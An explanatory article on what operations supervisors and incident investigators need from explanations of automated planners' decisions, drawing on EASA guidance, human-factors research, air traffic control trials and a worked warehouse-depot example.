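# Explaining AI decisions in operations: what supervisors need to review exceptions and investigate incidents

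## What does it mean to explain an automated operational decision?

Operations are the day-to-day running of things that cannot simply stop, such as delivery fleets, warehouses, air traffic, electricity grids, refineries and other process plants, and software services. Much of the work is deciding what goes where and when, and software now makes many of these decisions. A planner is a system that chooses a sequence of actions, such as a route, a schedule or an aircraft clearance, to reach a goal. Two people in particular may need its choices explained. A reviewer is the supervisor who accepts, changes or rejects a decision while operations are under way. An investigator afterwards reconstructs an incident, which is an event that caused harm or nearly did.

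How much the planner decides alone varies widely between industries. Amazon's robotics division reports in *DeepFleet* (2025) that the company has deployed hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. Nobody could approve each turn they make. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) describe more manual work in other industries in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. Grid engineers deal with an overloaded line by running simulations and drawing on experience, with little automated advice. Railway dispatchers get routing options from a traffic management system. Air traffic controllers have final responsibility for safety, and how many aircraft they can watch is the main limit on how many can use a piece of airspace.

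### Supervision by exception

When a planner makes more decisions than people can read, organisations let most through unreviewed and send a few to a person. An exception is a decision or situation that an automated system, or a rule monitoring it, refers to a person for judgement. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace the practice to factory management. In 1911 Frederick Taylor advised managers to read only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the especially good and bad departures from the average. In the 1970s engineers used a computer to do the assistant's work.

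The sequence starts when the planner computes a decision. A check then compares the decision, or the situation around it, with a criterion. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design for power grids in which the criterion is the planner's own confidence, and operators get an alarm in advance when it is low. In *Flowr* (2026), a system for supermarket supply chains, a monitoring program checks for late deliveries, spikes in demand and stock near its expiry date, then sends the manager a ranked alert with a recommended remedy. The reviewer judges the case, and the system logs what happened.

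A decision record consists of the stored inputs, outputs, software version and human actions belonging to one automated decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lets the reviewer confirm, correct or escalate, and calls for the workflow to record the choice, the time and the reason. An organisation that checks such a log against the right answers can separate the machine errors that reviewers caught from those they let through, and from correct outputs that they changed. *Guarded Commits* (2026), on human approval in language-model workflows, also logs why the workflow called for a person, including the check that failed. It treats disagreement between person and machine as a sign of how reviews turn out, not of who was right.

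*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common labels for human oversight. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight by time instead. Real-time oversight halts or changes single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight often works on data from days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. Reviewers do real-time oversight, while an investigator's findings mostly inform systemic oversight.

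Supervision by exception depends on accurate flags, which are hard to set. Suppose an automated planner makes 10,000 decisions a day, ten of them bad, and a monitor catches all ten but also flags 1% of the good ones. The reviewer receives about 110 flags, about 100 of them false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software operations, where automated monitors inspect every action and people see only selected cases.

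Timing is the other difficulty. Dekker and Woods asked four working air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to handle an emergency in a future airspace where pilots choose their own routes. An aircraft had lost its radio and altitude reporting just after announcing a climb. The controllers considered taking all incoming aircraft under direct control, then only the nearest ones, then just issuing a warning, but decided against each. One finally asked, "do we have to do anything?" Stepping in early was hard to justify because nobody yet knew which aircraft the problem would affect, but waiting for better evidence used up the time in which a controller could still help. The study involved only a handful of people, using static displays without time pressure, so it cannot show how often this dilemma would arise. It does show that a fixed alarm threshold will not remove the dilemma,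 because the computer's alarm comes either too early to mean much or too late to be useful.

Dekker and Woods also use "exception" more narrowly than most. They call a process that departs from expectations an anomaly, and reserve "exception" for the judgement that whoever is handling the anomaly is not coping, or soon will not be. Thresholds detect anomalies, so a person still has to make the harder judgement of whether the handler is coping.

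### The depot

In an invented depot, driverless vehicles carry goods from the racks to the loading doors along two aisles, one longer than the other. A learned planner, whose choices come from a trained model rather than hand-written rules or search, sends vehicle 7 by the longer aisle. A rule flags any route much longer than the shortest possible one, so the system asks a reviewer to approve this route. This is level five on the ten-level scale of supervisory control that Dekker and Woods reproduce, where the machine acts if the supervisor agrees. At level six, it would act unless the supervisor vetoed the action in time. The reviewer has perhaps half a minute to decide and approves the route, and vehicle 7 arrives without trouble. A week later, the planner makes a similar choice for another vehicle, the trip ends in a collision, and an investigator has to find out why.

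### Rules, search and trained policies

How a route can be explained depends on how the planner chose it. A rule-based planner applies conditions that people wrote down, such as "take the shortest aisle that is open". A search or optimisation planner compares many possible plans against a stated objective and returns the best one it finds. A learned planner applies a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions learned in training.

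Real systems often combine explicit rules with learned models. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a classic search method that ranks robots by priority and plans their paths one at a time, each avoiding the paths already fixed. The ranking can come from a written rule, such as one based on how far each robot has to travel, or from random shuffling. Zheng and colleagues trained a neural network to produce it, and throughput in simulated warehouses rose by 25% on average over random orders. A supervisor of such a system could tell from the search that a robot waited because one with higher priority needed the same spot. But the network set that priority, and the researchers had to study maps of its behaviour before they could report that it tends to favour robots stuck in congestion.

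Their network learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical score. Sutton and Barto's textbook defines the basic terms in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The state is the description of the situation that the program receives at each step. An action is one of the choices available in that state. After each action, the program receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy, written π, gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

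In a warehouse, the state and the actions are fairly plain lists. In *DeepFleet*, the state of one robot consists of its position, heading, goal and load, and its actions are to move forward, turn, load or unload, and wait. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026), which deals with storage bins, the state includes the queues at human and robotic workstations, and an action combines three two-way choices, so there are eight possible actions. Anything the designers leave out of the state can influence the choice only through something they included. For example, the depot's planner cannot take wet floors into account if it receives no data about them.

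A good action may pay off only later, so training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards still to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the less distant rewards count. The expected future reward of an action, its Q-value, is the average return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on:

q(s, a) = E[G | s, a]

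Suppose the planner loses one point for every ten seconds of travel in the depot, and γ is 1. The short aisle takes four ten-second steps when it is clear and ten when there is a queue, and at this hour a queue forms half the time. Its Q-value is the average of −4 and −10, which is −7. The longer aisle always takes six steps, so its Q-value is −6 and the planner picks it. The choice is sensible, but a reviewer who sees only −7 and −6 learns which aisle scored higher, not that queues were the reason. In a real planner, both values would also be estimates that might be wrong, and some learned planners produce action probabilities without computing Q-values. The scores also depend on how the reward is designed. If the designers attached no penalty to passing close to people, the scores will not reflect that danger.

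### Three things called explanation

Someone who asks for an explanation of vehicle 7's route may want to know how the planner works in general, why it chose that route, or what caused a particular outcome. These questions need different evidence, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

A general account of the planner covers the data it receives, what its designers made it optimise and how well it performs. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) observes that measures of overall performance can justify a system, or count against it, without explaining any particular decision. The depot's manager may know that the planner cut average delivery times but not know why it avoided the short aisle on Tuesday.

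Explaining the decision means saying what led the planner to choose this route over the alternatives in that state. The reviewer needs this explanation and can get it before anyone knows how the trip will end.

Explaining the collision means looking at much more than the planner. A brake may have failed, the map may have been out of date, somebody may have set the flagging threshold too high, or a reviewer may have approved too hastily. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that accountability requires causal explanations like these, which show what different people contributed to the result. The planner's choice of the longer aisle may have been sound, and an investigator could know exactly why it made that choice without knowing why two vehicles met there.

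A rule-based planner can print the rule it applied, but for a trained policy, engineers often rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the planner has computed its decision. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) contrasts such explanations with transparent models, whose behaviour people can readily understand. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the vast majority of work on explainable AI produces simplified approximations of complex decision-making functions.

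An approximate explanation can describe conditions correctly and still misreport why the planner acted. Suppose the reviewer's screen displays "longer aisle chosen because of congestion", and the program that produced the message only checked the traffic map. There may well be congestion, but the policy may have responded to something else, such as the time of day, which coincided with queues in training. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) calls this fidelity and lists it as a separate test from how easily users understand an explanation. Users would easily understand the congestion message whether or not it is faithful. If it is unfaithful, it could do real damage in the depot, because a reviewer who believes it will expect the planner to return to the short aisle when the queue clears.

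### The person left with the rare cases

Supervision by exception assumes that the person who receives the exceptions can judge them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which focused on process plants and included some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest.

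The operator then comes to those tasks out of practice, because manual skills deteriorate without use. Knowledge of how a plant behaves also develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has to act on minimal information. Constant watching does not solve this, since even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Asking operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

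The last step of Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to the reviewer, who is left with "an impossible task". If people can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than they can, using more factors and more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The reviewer can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, so when the reviewer disagrees with the computer, it is unclear which decision should stand.

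This is an argument rather than an experiment, though it draws on earlier studies of attention and skill. It is strongest where the reviewer has only the planner's data. A depot reviewer who has just walked past a puddle in the longer aisle has information the planner lacks, so that reviewer's check is useful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to present-day AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. It describes users who approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention. Some of its evidence comes from developers' self-reports, and it calls the evidence for the wider effect "emerging".

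Approving without looking is one form of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the automation raised no alarm. The depot's reviewer could make both errors, approving one dangerous route because the planner proposed it and never looking at another because no rule flagged it. Experiments can measure how large these effects are and whether explanations reduce them.

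Bainbridge proposed that when a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria, and work at a pace, that the person can follow, even if this is less technically efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace the sequence of decisions back to where the disagreement begins. A written rule allows this tracing, as does a small enough search. The depot's trained policy does not, because it gives the reviewer only two scores.

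## What makes an explanation useful to a supervisor?

The reviewer's two scores, −7 and −6, correctly show how the planner ranked the aisles, but they barely help the reviewer decide whether to approve the route. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers an explanation relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate (*Concept Paper* on machine learning, Issue 02, 2024).

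A message can be true, easy to read and popular with staff, and still fail this test because it leaves the reader unable to tell a good route from a bad one. The test also doesn't require an explanation to make people trust the system. EASA points out that a warning about a malfunction will not increase a user's trust. A reviewer would still badly want that warning.

EASA applies the test to what it calls operational explainability, the information that people working with a system need about how it reached its results. These people include flight crews, air traffic controllers, their room supervisors and maintenance engineers. EASA separately covers the needs of engineers and investigators who study the model itself. EASA's paper is guidance that prepares for formal rules.

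### EASA's five attributes

To give assessors specific things to check, EASA divides operational explainability into five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Eight objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-17, set out what a company seeking approval should do to address these attributes.

Under EXP-10, the company determines how much explanation each output needs according to who makes which decisions. A display that only improves a pilot's view of nearby traffic needs nothing beyond ordinary interface design. A recommended diversion needs an explanation because the pilot still has to judge it. When a system acts alone but a person can override it, that person needs enough information to know when to step in.

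EXP-11 covers understandability. The explanation must be clear and unambiguous, and it must help users carry out their task. EXP-12 contains the relevance test, and EASA suggests six kinds of content that could help an explanation pass it. For vehicle 7, they might look like this:

| Suggested content | What the reviewer might read |
|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the loading door in the shortest expected time |
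| Training background | Trained on this depot's traffic, without data on floor conditions |
| Reasoning | At this hour, a queue forms in the short aisle half the time |
| Context considered | Time of day and positions of other vehicles |
| Trade-off | Loses 20 seconds if the short aisle is clear, saves 40 if it is not |
| Data sources | Vehicle positions, updated two seconds ago |

Each line helps a reviewer find a different kind of mistake. A reviewer who has just seen a puddle in the longer aisle learns most from the training background, which shows that the planner cannot account for the water. One who knows that vehicle 7 is carrying glass may object to the goal. If the positions were ten minutes old, the last line would matter most. EASA offers the list as a first set of examples, so a designer still has to choose among them.

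In EXP-13 and EXP-14, "level of abstraction" means the amount of detail in an explanation. A long explanation takes effort to absorb and may be useless in an emergency, while a very short one may leave the user confused. EASA wants designers to set the level according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system, and to let users adjust it where the system allows this. The advice on trust is questionable. EASA observes that people who trust a system may accept fewer details, which is plausible, but designing explanations on that basis would give the least evidence to reviewers who already trust the planner too much.

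EXP-15 and EXP-16 deal with when explanations should be given. Some explanation happens in training, before operations begin, so that users understand how a system works and can interpret its behaviour themselves. During operations, EASA wants information to come before any action that affects how people conduct the operation. For example, a system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage should alert the crew first, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. When there is no time to read, the explanation can come afterwards. Users should also be able to ask for more.

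Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025) turned these ideas into a working design in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*. Their assistant proposes an order of take-offs and landings to controllers in the tower at Alicante, a Spanish airport with one runway. It offers four levels of detail, each with a reading time:

- an overview of expected traffic, in under five seconds
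- a change in the order and its main reason, in under ten seconds
- the data behind the change, in under a minute
- a log of all changes for debriefing after the shift, in one to five minutes

Controllers hover over or click on an aircraft's number to see more information. The designers started with a six-level scheme for military information systems, whose most detailed level takes over an hour to read, and dropped the levels that controllers found unnecessary.

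The designers expect controllers to use the ten-second level most. Its basic explanation is the phrase "Expected time to use the runway" followed by a clock time. Venditti and colleagues preferred this to several longer versions. A controller can compare that time with their own estimate and notice a bad prediction. But the program chooses the order that finishes all the traffic soonest, and one aircraft's time does not explain why it should go ahead of another. The early sessions used rough prototypes, and the paper does not report how many people took part, so it is too soon to say whether controllers would catch a bad sequence.

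EXP-17 covers validity in one sentence, an instruction to the company to ensure that each explanation is valid. It suggests ways to meet the other attributes, but none for validity. That is a serious gap, because the depot's congestion message could seem to meet all the other objectives and still be unfaithful.

EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 03 for comment in June. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent, so it would cover planners like the depot's. The announcement mentions no change to the five attributes. EASA (2026) still asks that the level of explanation suit the safety and operational context in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities.

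### Why this aisle and not that one?

EASA's list does not include the alternative that the planner rejected. The computer scientist Tim Miller would regard that as a large omission. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He complained that developers of explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

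One of Miller's main findings is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. The right answer depends on that alternative. If the reviewer wonders why vehicle 7 did not take the short aisle, the answer is that the short aisle takes 70 seconds on average at this hour and the longer one takes 60. If the reviewer wonders why the vehicle did not wait to see whether a queue would form, the answer has to address the downsides of waiting. If the reviewer wonders why vehicle 7 got this job instead of vehicle 4, the aisles may be irrelevant.

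In supervision by exception, the rule that flagged a decision is a good clue to which alternative the reviewer has in mind. The depot's rule flags unusually long routes, so the reviewer is probably comparing the flagged route with the shortest one. A rule that flags vehicles passing close to people would suggest a different comparison. Designers could store a likely alternative with each flagging rule and let the reviewer pick another.

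Miller also found that explanations are selective. Any event has a huge number of causes, but people mention only one or two. They tend to choose causes that are unusual or that somebody could have changed, and leave out what the listener already knows. The depot's layout, the penalty for each ten seconds of travel and a long history of training all contributed to vehicle 7's route, but the reviewer wants to hear about the queue.

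Selecting what to include in an explanation saves time, but whoever selects also decides which mistakes the reviewer can see. A message that mentions only the queue leaves out the fact that the planner had no information about wet floors. In ordinary conversation, a listener can ask a follow-up question, which is one reason to take seriously EASA's objective on requests for more detail.

Miller also reports that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, which could tempt designers of learned planners to present correlations as causes. For example, "A lorry is blocking the exit, so vehicles are backing up" sounds better than "queues form half the time at this hour", but the depot's planner may have learned only that queues tend to form at that hour. If a designer presented this pattern as the effect of a blocked exit, the reviewer would be satisfied but misinformed. Miller's review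 describes the explanations people offer and accept, and people accept many wrong ones, so its findings help much more with the form of an explanation than with its truth.

### Goals, reasoning and projected outcomes

Human factors researchers use "transparency" to mean showing operators an automated system's goals, reasoning and expected outcomes. The best-known version is a three-level model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which an operator perceives what is going on, understands what it means and anticipates what will happen next.

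At Chen's first level, the display presents the system's goal, its current state and the action it intends to take. The second level adds its reasoning, including the constraints it is working under. The third adds what the system expects to happen, how likely success is and how uncertain the forecast is. For vehicle 7, the levels might read:

1. Going to the loading door by the longer aisle, to arrive as early as possible.
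2. The short aisle has a queue half the time at this hour.
3. Expected to arrive in 60 seconds.

EASA's six suggestions cover the first two levels fairly well but do not include a projected outcome, which a reviewer could check against events. If vehicle 7 has not arrived after 90 seconds, something has gone wrong, whatever the reasoning was. Chen's levels do not require a comparison, so a display could satisfy all of them without showing the short aisle.

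Combining the two approaches gives a line that takes a few seconds to read: "Longer aisle, 60 seconds. Short aisle, 40 if clear or 100 with a queue; queues form half the time at this hour." A reviewer who can see on camera that the short aisle is empty, with nothing approaching it, now has a good reason to reject the planner's choice. The line still doesn't help a reviewer who is worried about the floor. Forecasts and comparisons use the planner's own information, so they don't show what it leaves out. The explanation would have to state that separately.

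### Controllers watching Hawk and Falcon

Air traffic controllers have tried displays of this kind. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing software agents that propose clearances, such as a change of height or heading. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports how controllers reacted to two of these agents.

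Hawk follows rules and does not plan beyond its next clearance. Falcon is an optimiser. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon searches for that aircraft's most efficient path and identifies which other aircraft are relevant to it. It then identifies the aircraft relevant to those and plans for the whole group together.

After talking to controllers, the researchers chose to display the relevant aircraft and the agent's plan. Relevant aircraft are those that limit what a selected aircraft can safely and efficiently do because the two might lose the required separation of 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet. Coloured circles marked them on the screen. Falcon's plans appeared as lines. Both displays included a scrolling list of the agent's recent clearances, and controllers had to infer Hawk's intentions from that list. In Chen's terms, the circles show part of the reasoning, and Falcon's lines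 show the intended actions and where they lead. The researchers chose both because they match how controllers already work, regardless of how the software works internally.

The controllers then watched each agent handle traffic in a simulated sector and said what they were thinking. Procter and colleagues analysed whether the agents had identified the right aircraft, whether the clearances made sense given those aircraft, and how this affected trust.

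The circles revealed a mistake by Hawk, which had marked an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was 12 knots, which means the faster aircraft gains one nautical mile every five minutes. One of them called the difference "basically nothing", and they concluded that Hawk was too cautious. The explanation passed EASA's test, since a coloured circle was enough for experts to find the mistake and work out its cause.

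They were also baffled that Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft called AKK8, although a competent controller would have let it return to its own navigation. "We don't understand why it's still being vectored," one said, meaning steered by headings. This was a contrastive question, about why Hawk kept vectoring AKK8 rather than releasing it. The display showed the traffic that might constrain AKK8, but not Hawk's reason for keeping it on headings. Hawk's rules would contain that reason, so even a rule-based planner can be puzzling if the display does not show the relevant rule.

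Controllers generally found Hawk easier to follow than Falcon. They appreciated seeing Falcon's complete plans, but one said that "it is a lot to interpret". Falcon plans for many aircraft at once, so explaining one path means showing several others. Procter and colleagues conclude that complex agents need better ways of displaying their plans.

The controllers' trust depended on whether the agents controlled traffic well. One controller described growing "a lot more negative" as an agent repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good professional practice, and they did not always trust an agent that was safe and easy to follow. If the agents really were mediocre, the displays were useful because they gave controllers grounds for distrust, although a company that judged its explanations by how much trust they produced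 would have counted this as a failure.

The findings are preliminary. The paper does not report how many controllers took part, and it describes no sessions without the displays, so it cannot show how much the displays improved anyone's judgement. The controllers were also watching simulated traffic they were not responsible for. Thinking aloud may have made them look more closely than they would on a long shift.

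Copying the display for the depot poses another difficulty. Hawk and Falcon identify relevant aircraft as part of their calculations, so the screen can mark them. A trained policy may not contain a list of relevant vehicles, so a post-hoc explanation would have to estimate which vehicles influenced the route.

### Why importance charts seldom help on the floor

Developers often explain trained models with feature importance, a set of numbers estimating how much each input contributed to an output. SHAP and LIME are widely used methods for calculating these numbers. For vehicle 7, a chart might assign 60% of the decision to the time of day, 30% to the position of vehicle 4 and 10% to the weight of the load.

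Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) argue in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* that data scientists can interpret numerical explanations of a model's predictions, but factory operators can rarely act on them. One of their examples is a system of wearable sensors that predicted fatigue in 43 manufacturing workers. SHAP identified the movement of a chest sensor and the worker's maximum heart rate as the main predictors, and a dashboard displayed a running fatigue score. The developers hoped that schedulers would use the results to adapt people's work, but the dashboard did not suggest any change that an operator or scheduler could make. Pereira and colleagues would prefer an instruction to lower a workbench so that the worker does not have to reach overhead.

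The evidence comes from a review of published research, with a core of 39 papers, and the review recommends user studies to test instructions like this one. An instruction such as "Lower the bench" can also fail EASA's test, because it tells workers what to do without letting them judge whether it is right. Adding the reason, that they have been reaching overhead, lets them check the instruction, because they know whether they have.

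*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* is a guidebook of lessons from the EXPLAIN Project, a three-year European collaboration with 15 partners and eight industrial use cases. It concludes that developers design most explanations for technical experts, which leaves operators of continuous processes such as refining and papermaking with limited insight. In many of these plants, people need to understand causes, and the order and timing of events matter as much as the readings. If a chart ranks temperature as the top factor, an operator still can't tell whether the temperature caused the problem, resulted from it or merely rose at the same time.

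The guidebook also warns that developers separate the model from the tool that explains it, while operators often do not. An operator may therefore lose confidence in a sound model because its chart looks silly, or trust a poor model because its chart looks neat. These are lessons from a project, not measurements, but they fit what the charts leave out. The percentages for vehicle 7 don't show an alternative route, an expected outcome or whether the time of day should matter so much.

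Importance charts can help engineers find faults in the planner's training. If a chart showed that the planner relied heavily on a vehicle's serial number, an engineer would have good reason to suspect such a fault. But finding it takes time and knowledge of the model, and the depot's reviewer has about half a minute.

### What ships' officers say they want

People can find a chart clear even if it does not help them decide. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed maritime professionals and nautical students about an assistant for avoiding collisions. They recruited participants through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network. Of the 166 people who opened the online survey, 66 completed it. About half of those were captains or officers of the watch, the officers in charge of navigation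 during a shift.

The respondents looked at still images from electronic charts and ship-tracking displays, first of a simple encounter and then of crowded traffic, and described what they would do. Then they saw the same images with the assistant's decision and scores for how important the ship's speed and rudder had been to that decision.

Participants found the output easy to understand. Their average agreement that it was difficult to understand was 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their trust in the assistant was lukewarm. They tended to reject statements that it was deceptive or suspicious, but were neutral about positive statements. Their trust was about the same in both scenarios. Most said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do.

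That last answer is hard to interpret, because the assistant was always right and the respondents had mostly chosen the correct action already. An officer who examined the scores carefully and one who ignored them would have given the same answer. The questions about explanations were also a weak measure of quality. Statistical checks suggested that they measured three different things, so adding them up does not produce a meaningful score.

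Better questions would solve only part of the problem. People can report which explanations they like or believe help them, but they may be mistaken about what helps. Finding out whether explanations improve decisions requires experiments in which some of the advice is wrong.

The officers' written comments are more informative, because they draw on knowledge of the job that designers may lack. The officers worried about failed sensors, jammed signals and false satellite positions. They doubted that an assistant able to handle one encounter could handle a series of them. Some feared more alarms and distraction on the bridge. These comments suggest specific information to display, such as the source and condition of the data, and they support EASA's decision to list data sources.

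### Explanations for different jobs

The same decision may need a different explanation for each person it affects. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who used AI at work: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management settings, including restaurant-chain crew and a supply chain analyst. All had used their system for at least three months. In workplace interviews of about 90 minutes, they demonstrated the system and described what they needed from it.

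The doctors used AI to suggest diagnoses or mark possible abnormalities, but they made the decisions themselves, so they wanted explanations that helped them verify the suggestions. The bank staff worked with software that approved or refused loans. Checking a decision would not let them change it, but they had to deal with the customer, so they needed reasons and alternatives to pass on. In the third group, AI set schedules or made recommendations that became the expected course of action. These workers wanted to examine and challenge the system's patterns over time.

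A single decision at the depot could create all three needs. The reviewer has to verify the route. A clerk who phones a shop about a late delivery needs a reason the shopkeeper will understand. A loader who keeps getting the heaviest consignments wants to see a month of assignments, and an explanation of one route would not help.

Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations in which workers must answer for outcomes that the system decided. The depot's reviewer may be closer to this situation than the approval button suggests. The reviewer can reject a route, but that power means little with only half a minute and two scores to go on, and the log will still record the reviewer's approval.

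The interviews cannot show whether these needs come from the role AI plays. All the doctors were in the first group and all the bankers in the second, so the differences could also come from each industry's habits and rules. The sample of sixteen people, recruited through university mailing lists and workplace flyers, is also too small to show how common each need is.

Managers of large buildings seem to have several of these needs at once. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) describes them, drawing on two Austrian projects that use AI to control heating, ventilation and lighting. Facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort, and they have to understand the system's decisions, override them when necessary and explain failures to tenants or regulators. Zech and colleagues warn that operators who do not trust a system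 will turn it off, making its test performance irrelevant. They present this as project experience, not as the finding of a formal study. Still, it is a useful reminder that supervisors may respond to a bad explanation more drastically than their questionnaire answers would suggest.

### Experts and novices

EASA expects novices to need advice or detailed information to follow a proposal, and experienced users to need something different. There is limited evidence on how their needs differ. Jirak and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between seafarers with more and less experience at sea, but some of their groups had fewer than ten people, and a person's level of trust doesn't show how much detail they need.

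One respondent thought the assistant would give junior officers confidence in choosing the safest action. Others expected juniors to stop learning to judge traffic for themselves. The same explanation might help a new officer through a watch now but leave them less able to manage without it later.

The Bluebird sessions suggest that short explanations work for experts because experts supply the rest from memory. The controllers needed only a circle around TomJet because they already knew that a 12-knot difference was negligible. A trainee might have accepted from the same circle that the aircraft was relevant. Bainbridge argued that people lose this kind of knowledge when automation does the work. An organisation could therefore design a brief display that works for its current reviewers and find ten years later that their successors can read it but cannot tell when it is wrong.

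## What does a reviewer need to know when an exception comes up?

When the depot's rule flags vehicle 7's route, the reviewer sees a notice. The notice could explain why the system sent the route to a person or why the planner chose the longer aisle. These explanations are easy to confuse because both seem to answer the question "why am I seeing this?"

The flag on vehicle 7's route and the planner's choice of that route have almost entirely different explanations. The rule, which doesn't consider queues, flagged the route because it was 50% longer than the shortest one and the limit is 40%. The planner chose the route because of the expected queue, without using the 40% limit. If a notice merged the two explanations, as in "flagged for congestion in the short aisle", a reviewer could wrongly infer that a sensor had detected congestion. If the notice mentioned only the limit, a sensible route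 would look like a mistake.

What the reviewer needs to check depends on what triggered the exception. Low confidence means the planner's estimates don't clearly favour one option, so the reviewer should look at the alternatives. (Whether displaying a confidence figure improves people's decisions has to be tested by experiment.) A broken constraint means the plan violates a stated limit, perhaps because the battery won't last the trip, and the reviewer has to find out whether the limit really applies. An unfamiliar input, such as a type of load that never appeared in training, means all the planner's predictions may be unreliable, including the 60 seconds. When a decision merely crosses a written threshold, there may be nothing wrong with it.

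The reason for a flag is usually easier to report faithfully than the reason for a learned planner's decision. Software can print the rule that raised the flag and the numbers it compared, while the planner's reason often comes from a post-hoc explanation. If the screen presents both reasons in the same way, the reviewer will probably give them equal weight.

Some systems prompt a person for a missing fact instead of proposing a decision. Driverless-car companies, for example, employ remote assistants to answer questions from their cars. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The question showed which fact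 was uncertain, but not that "No" would send the car past the bus. The assistant may have known that from training and just had a poor view, but stating the action would add only a few words to the question.

### Seven items for vehicle 7

A reviewer needs at least seven pieces of information:

| Item | Notice for vehicle 7 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Route 50% longer than the shortest; the limit is 40% |
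| Proposed action | Longer aisle to the loading door, 60 seconds |
| Best alternative and its cost | Short aisle, 70 seconds on average (40 if clear, 100 with a queue) |
| Binding constraint | Queue in the short aisle half the time; the choice reverses below one time in three |
| What the system could not see | Floor conditions in either aisle |
| Time left | 30 seconds |
| If nobody answers | Vehicle 7 waits at the rack and holds up vehicle 4 |

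Engineers at RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, proposed a similar list for their control rooms. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) write that a task on the operator's screen should include the problem, its priority, the time left, the relevant context, the people involved, and suggested actions with how well each is likely to work. Their definition doesn't include what happens if nobody answers.

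The reviewer needs the trigger to know where to look first, the proposed action to know what they are approving, and the alternative to know what would be lost by rejecting that action. Sending vehicle 7 by the short aisle takes ten seconds longer on average, so a reviewer with any serious doubt about the longer aisle should reject it. If the alternative took an extra ten minutes, the same doubt might not justify a rejection.

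In an optimiser, a constraint is binding if relaxing it would allow a better plan. No hard limit keeps vehicle 7 out of the short aisle, so the nearest equivalent is the condition that would reverse the choice. If the chance of a queue is *p*, the short aisle takes 40 + 60*p* seconds on average, and the longer aisle takes 60. The short aisle is faster on average if *p* is below one third, so the reviewer can use the camera to check how likely a queue is.

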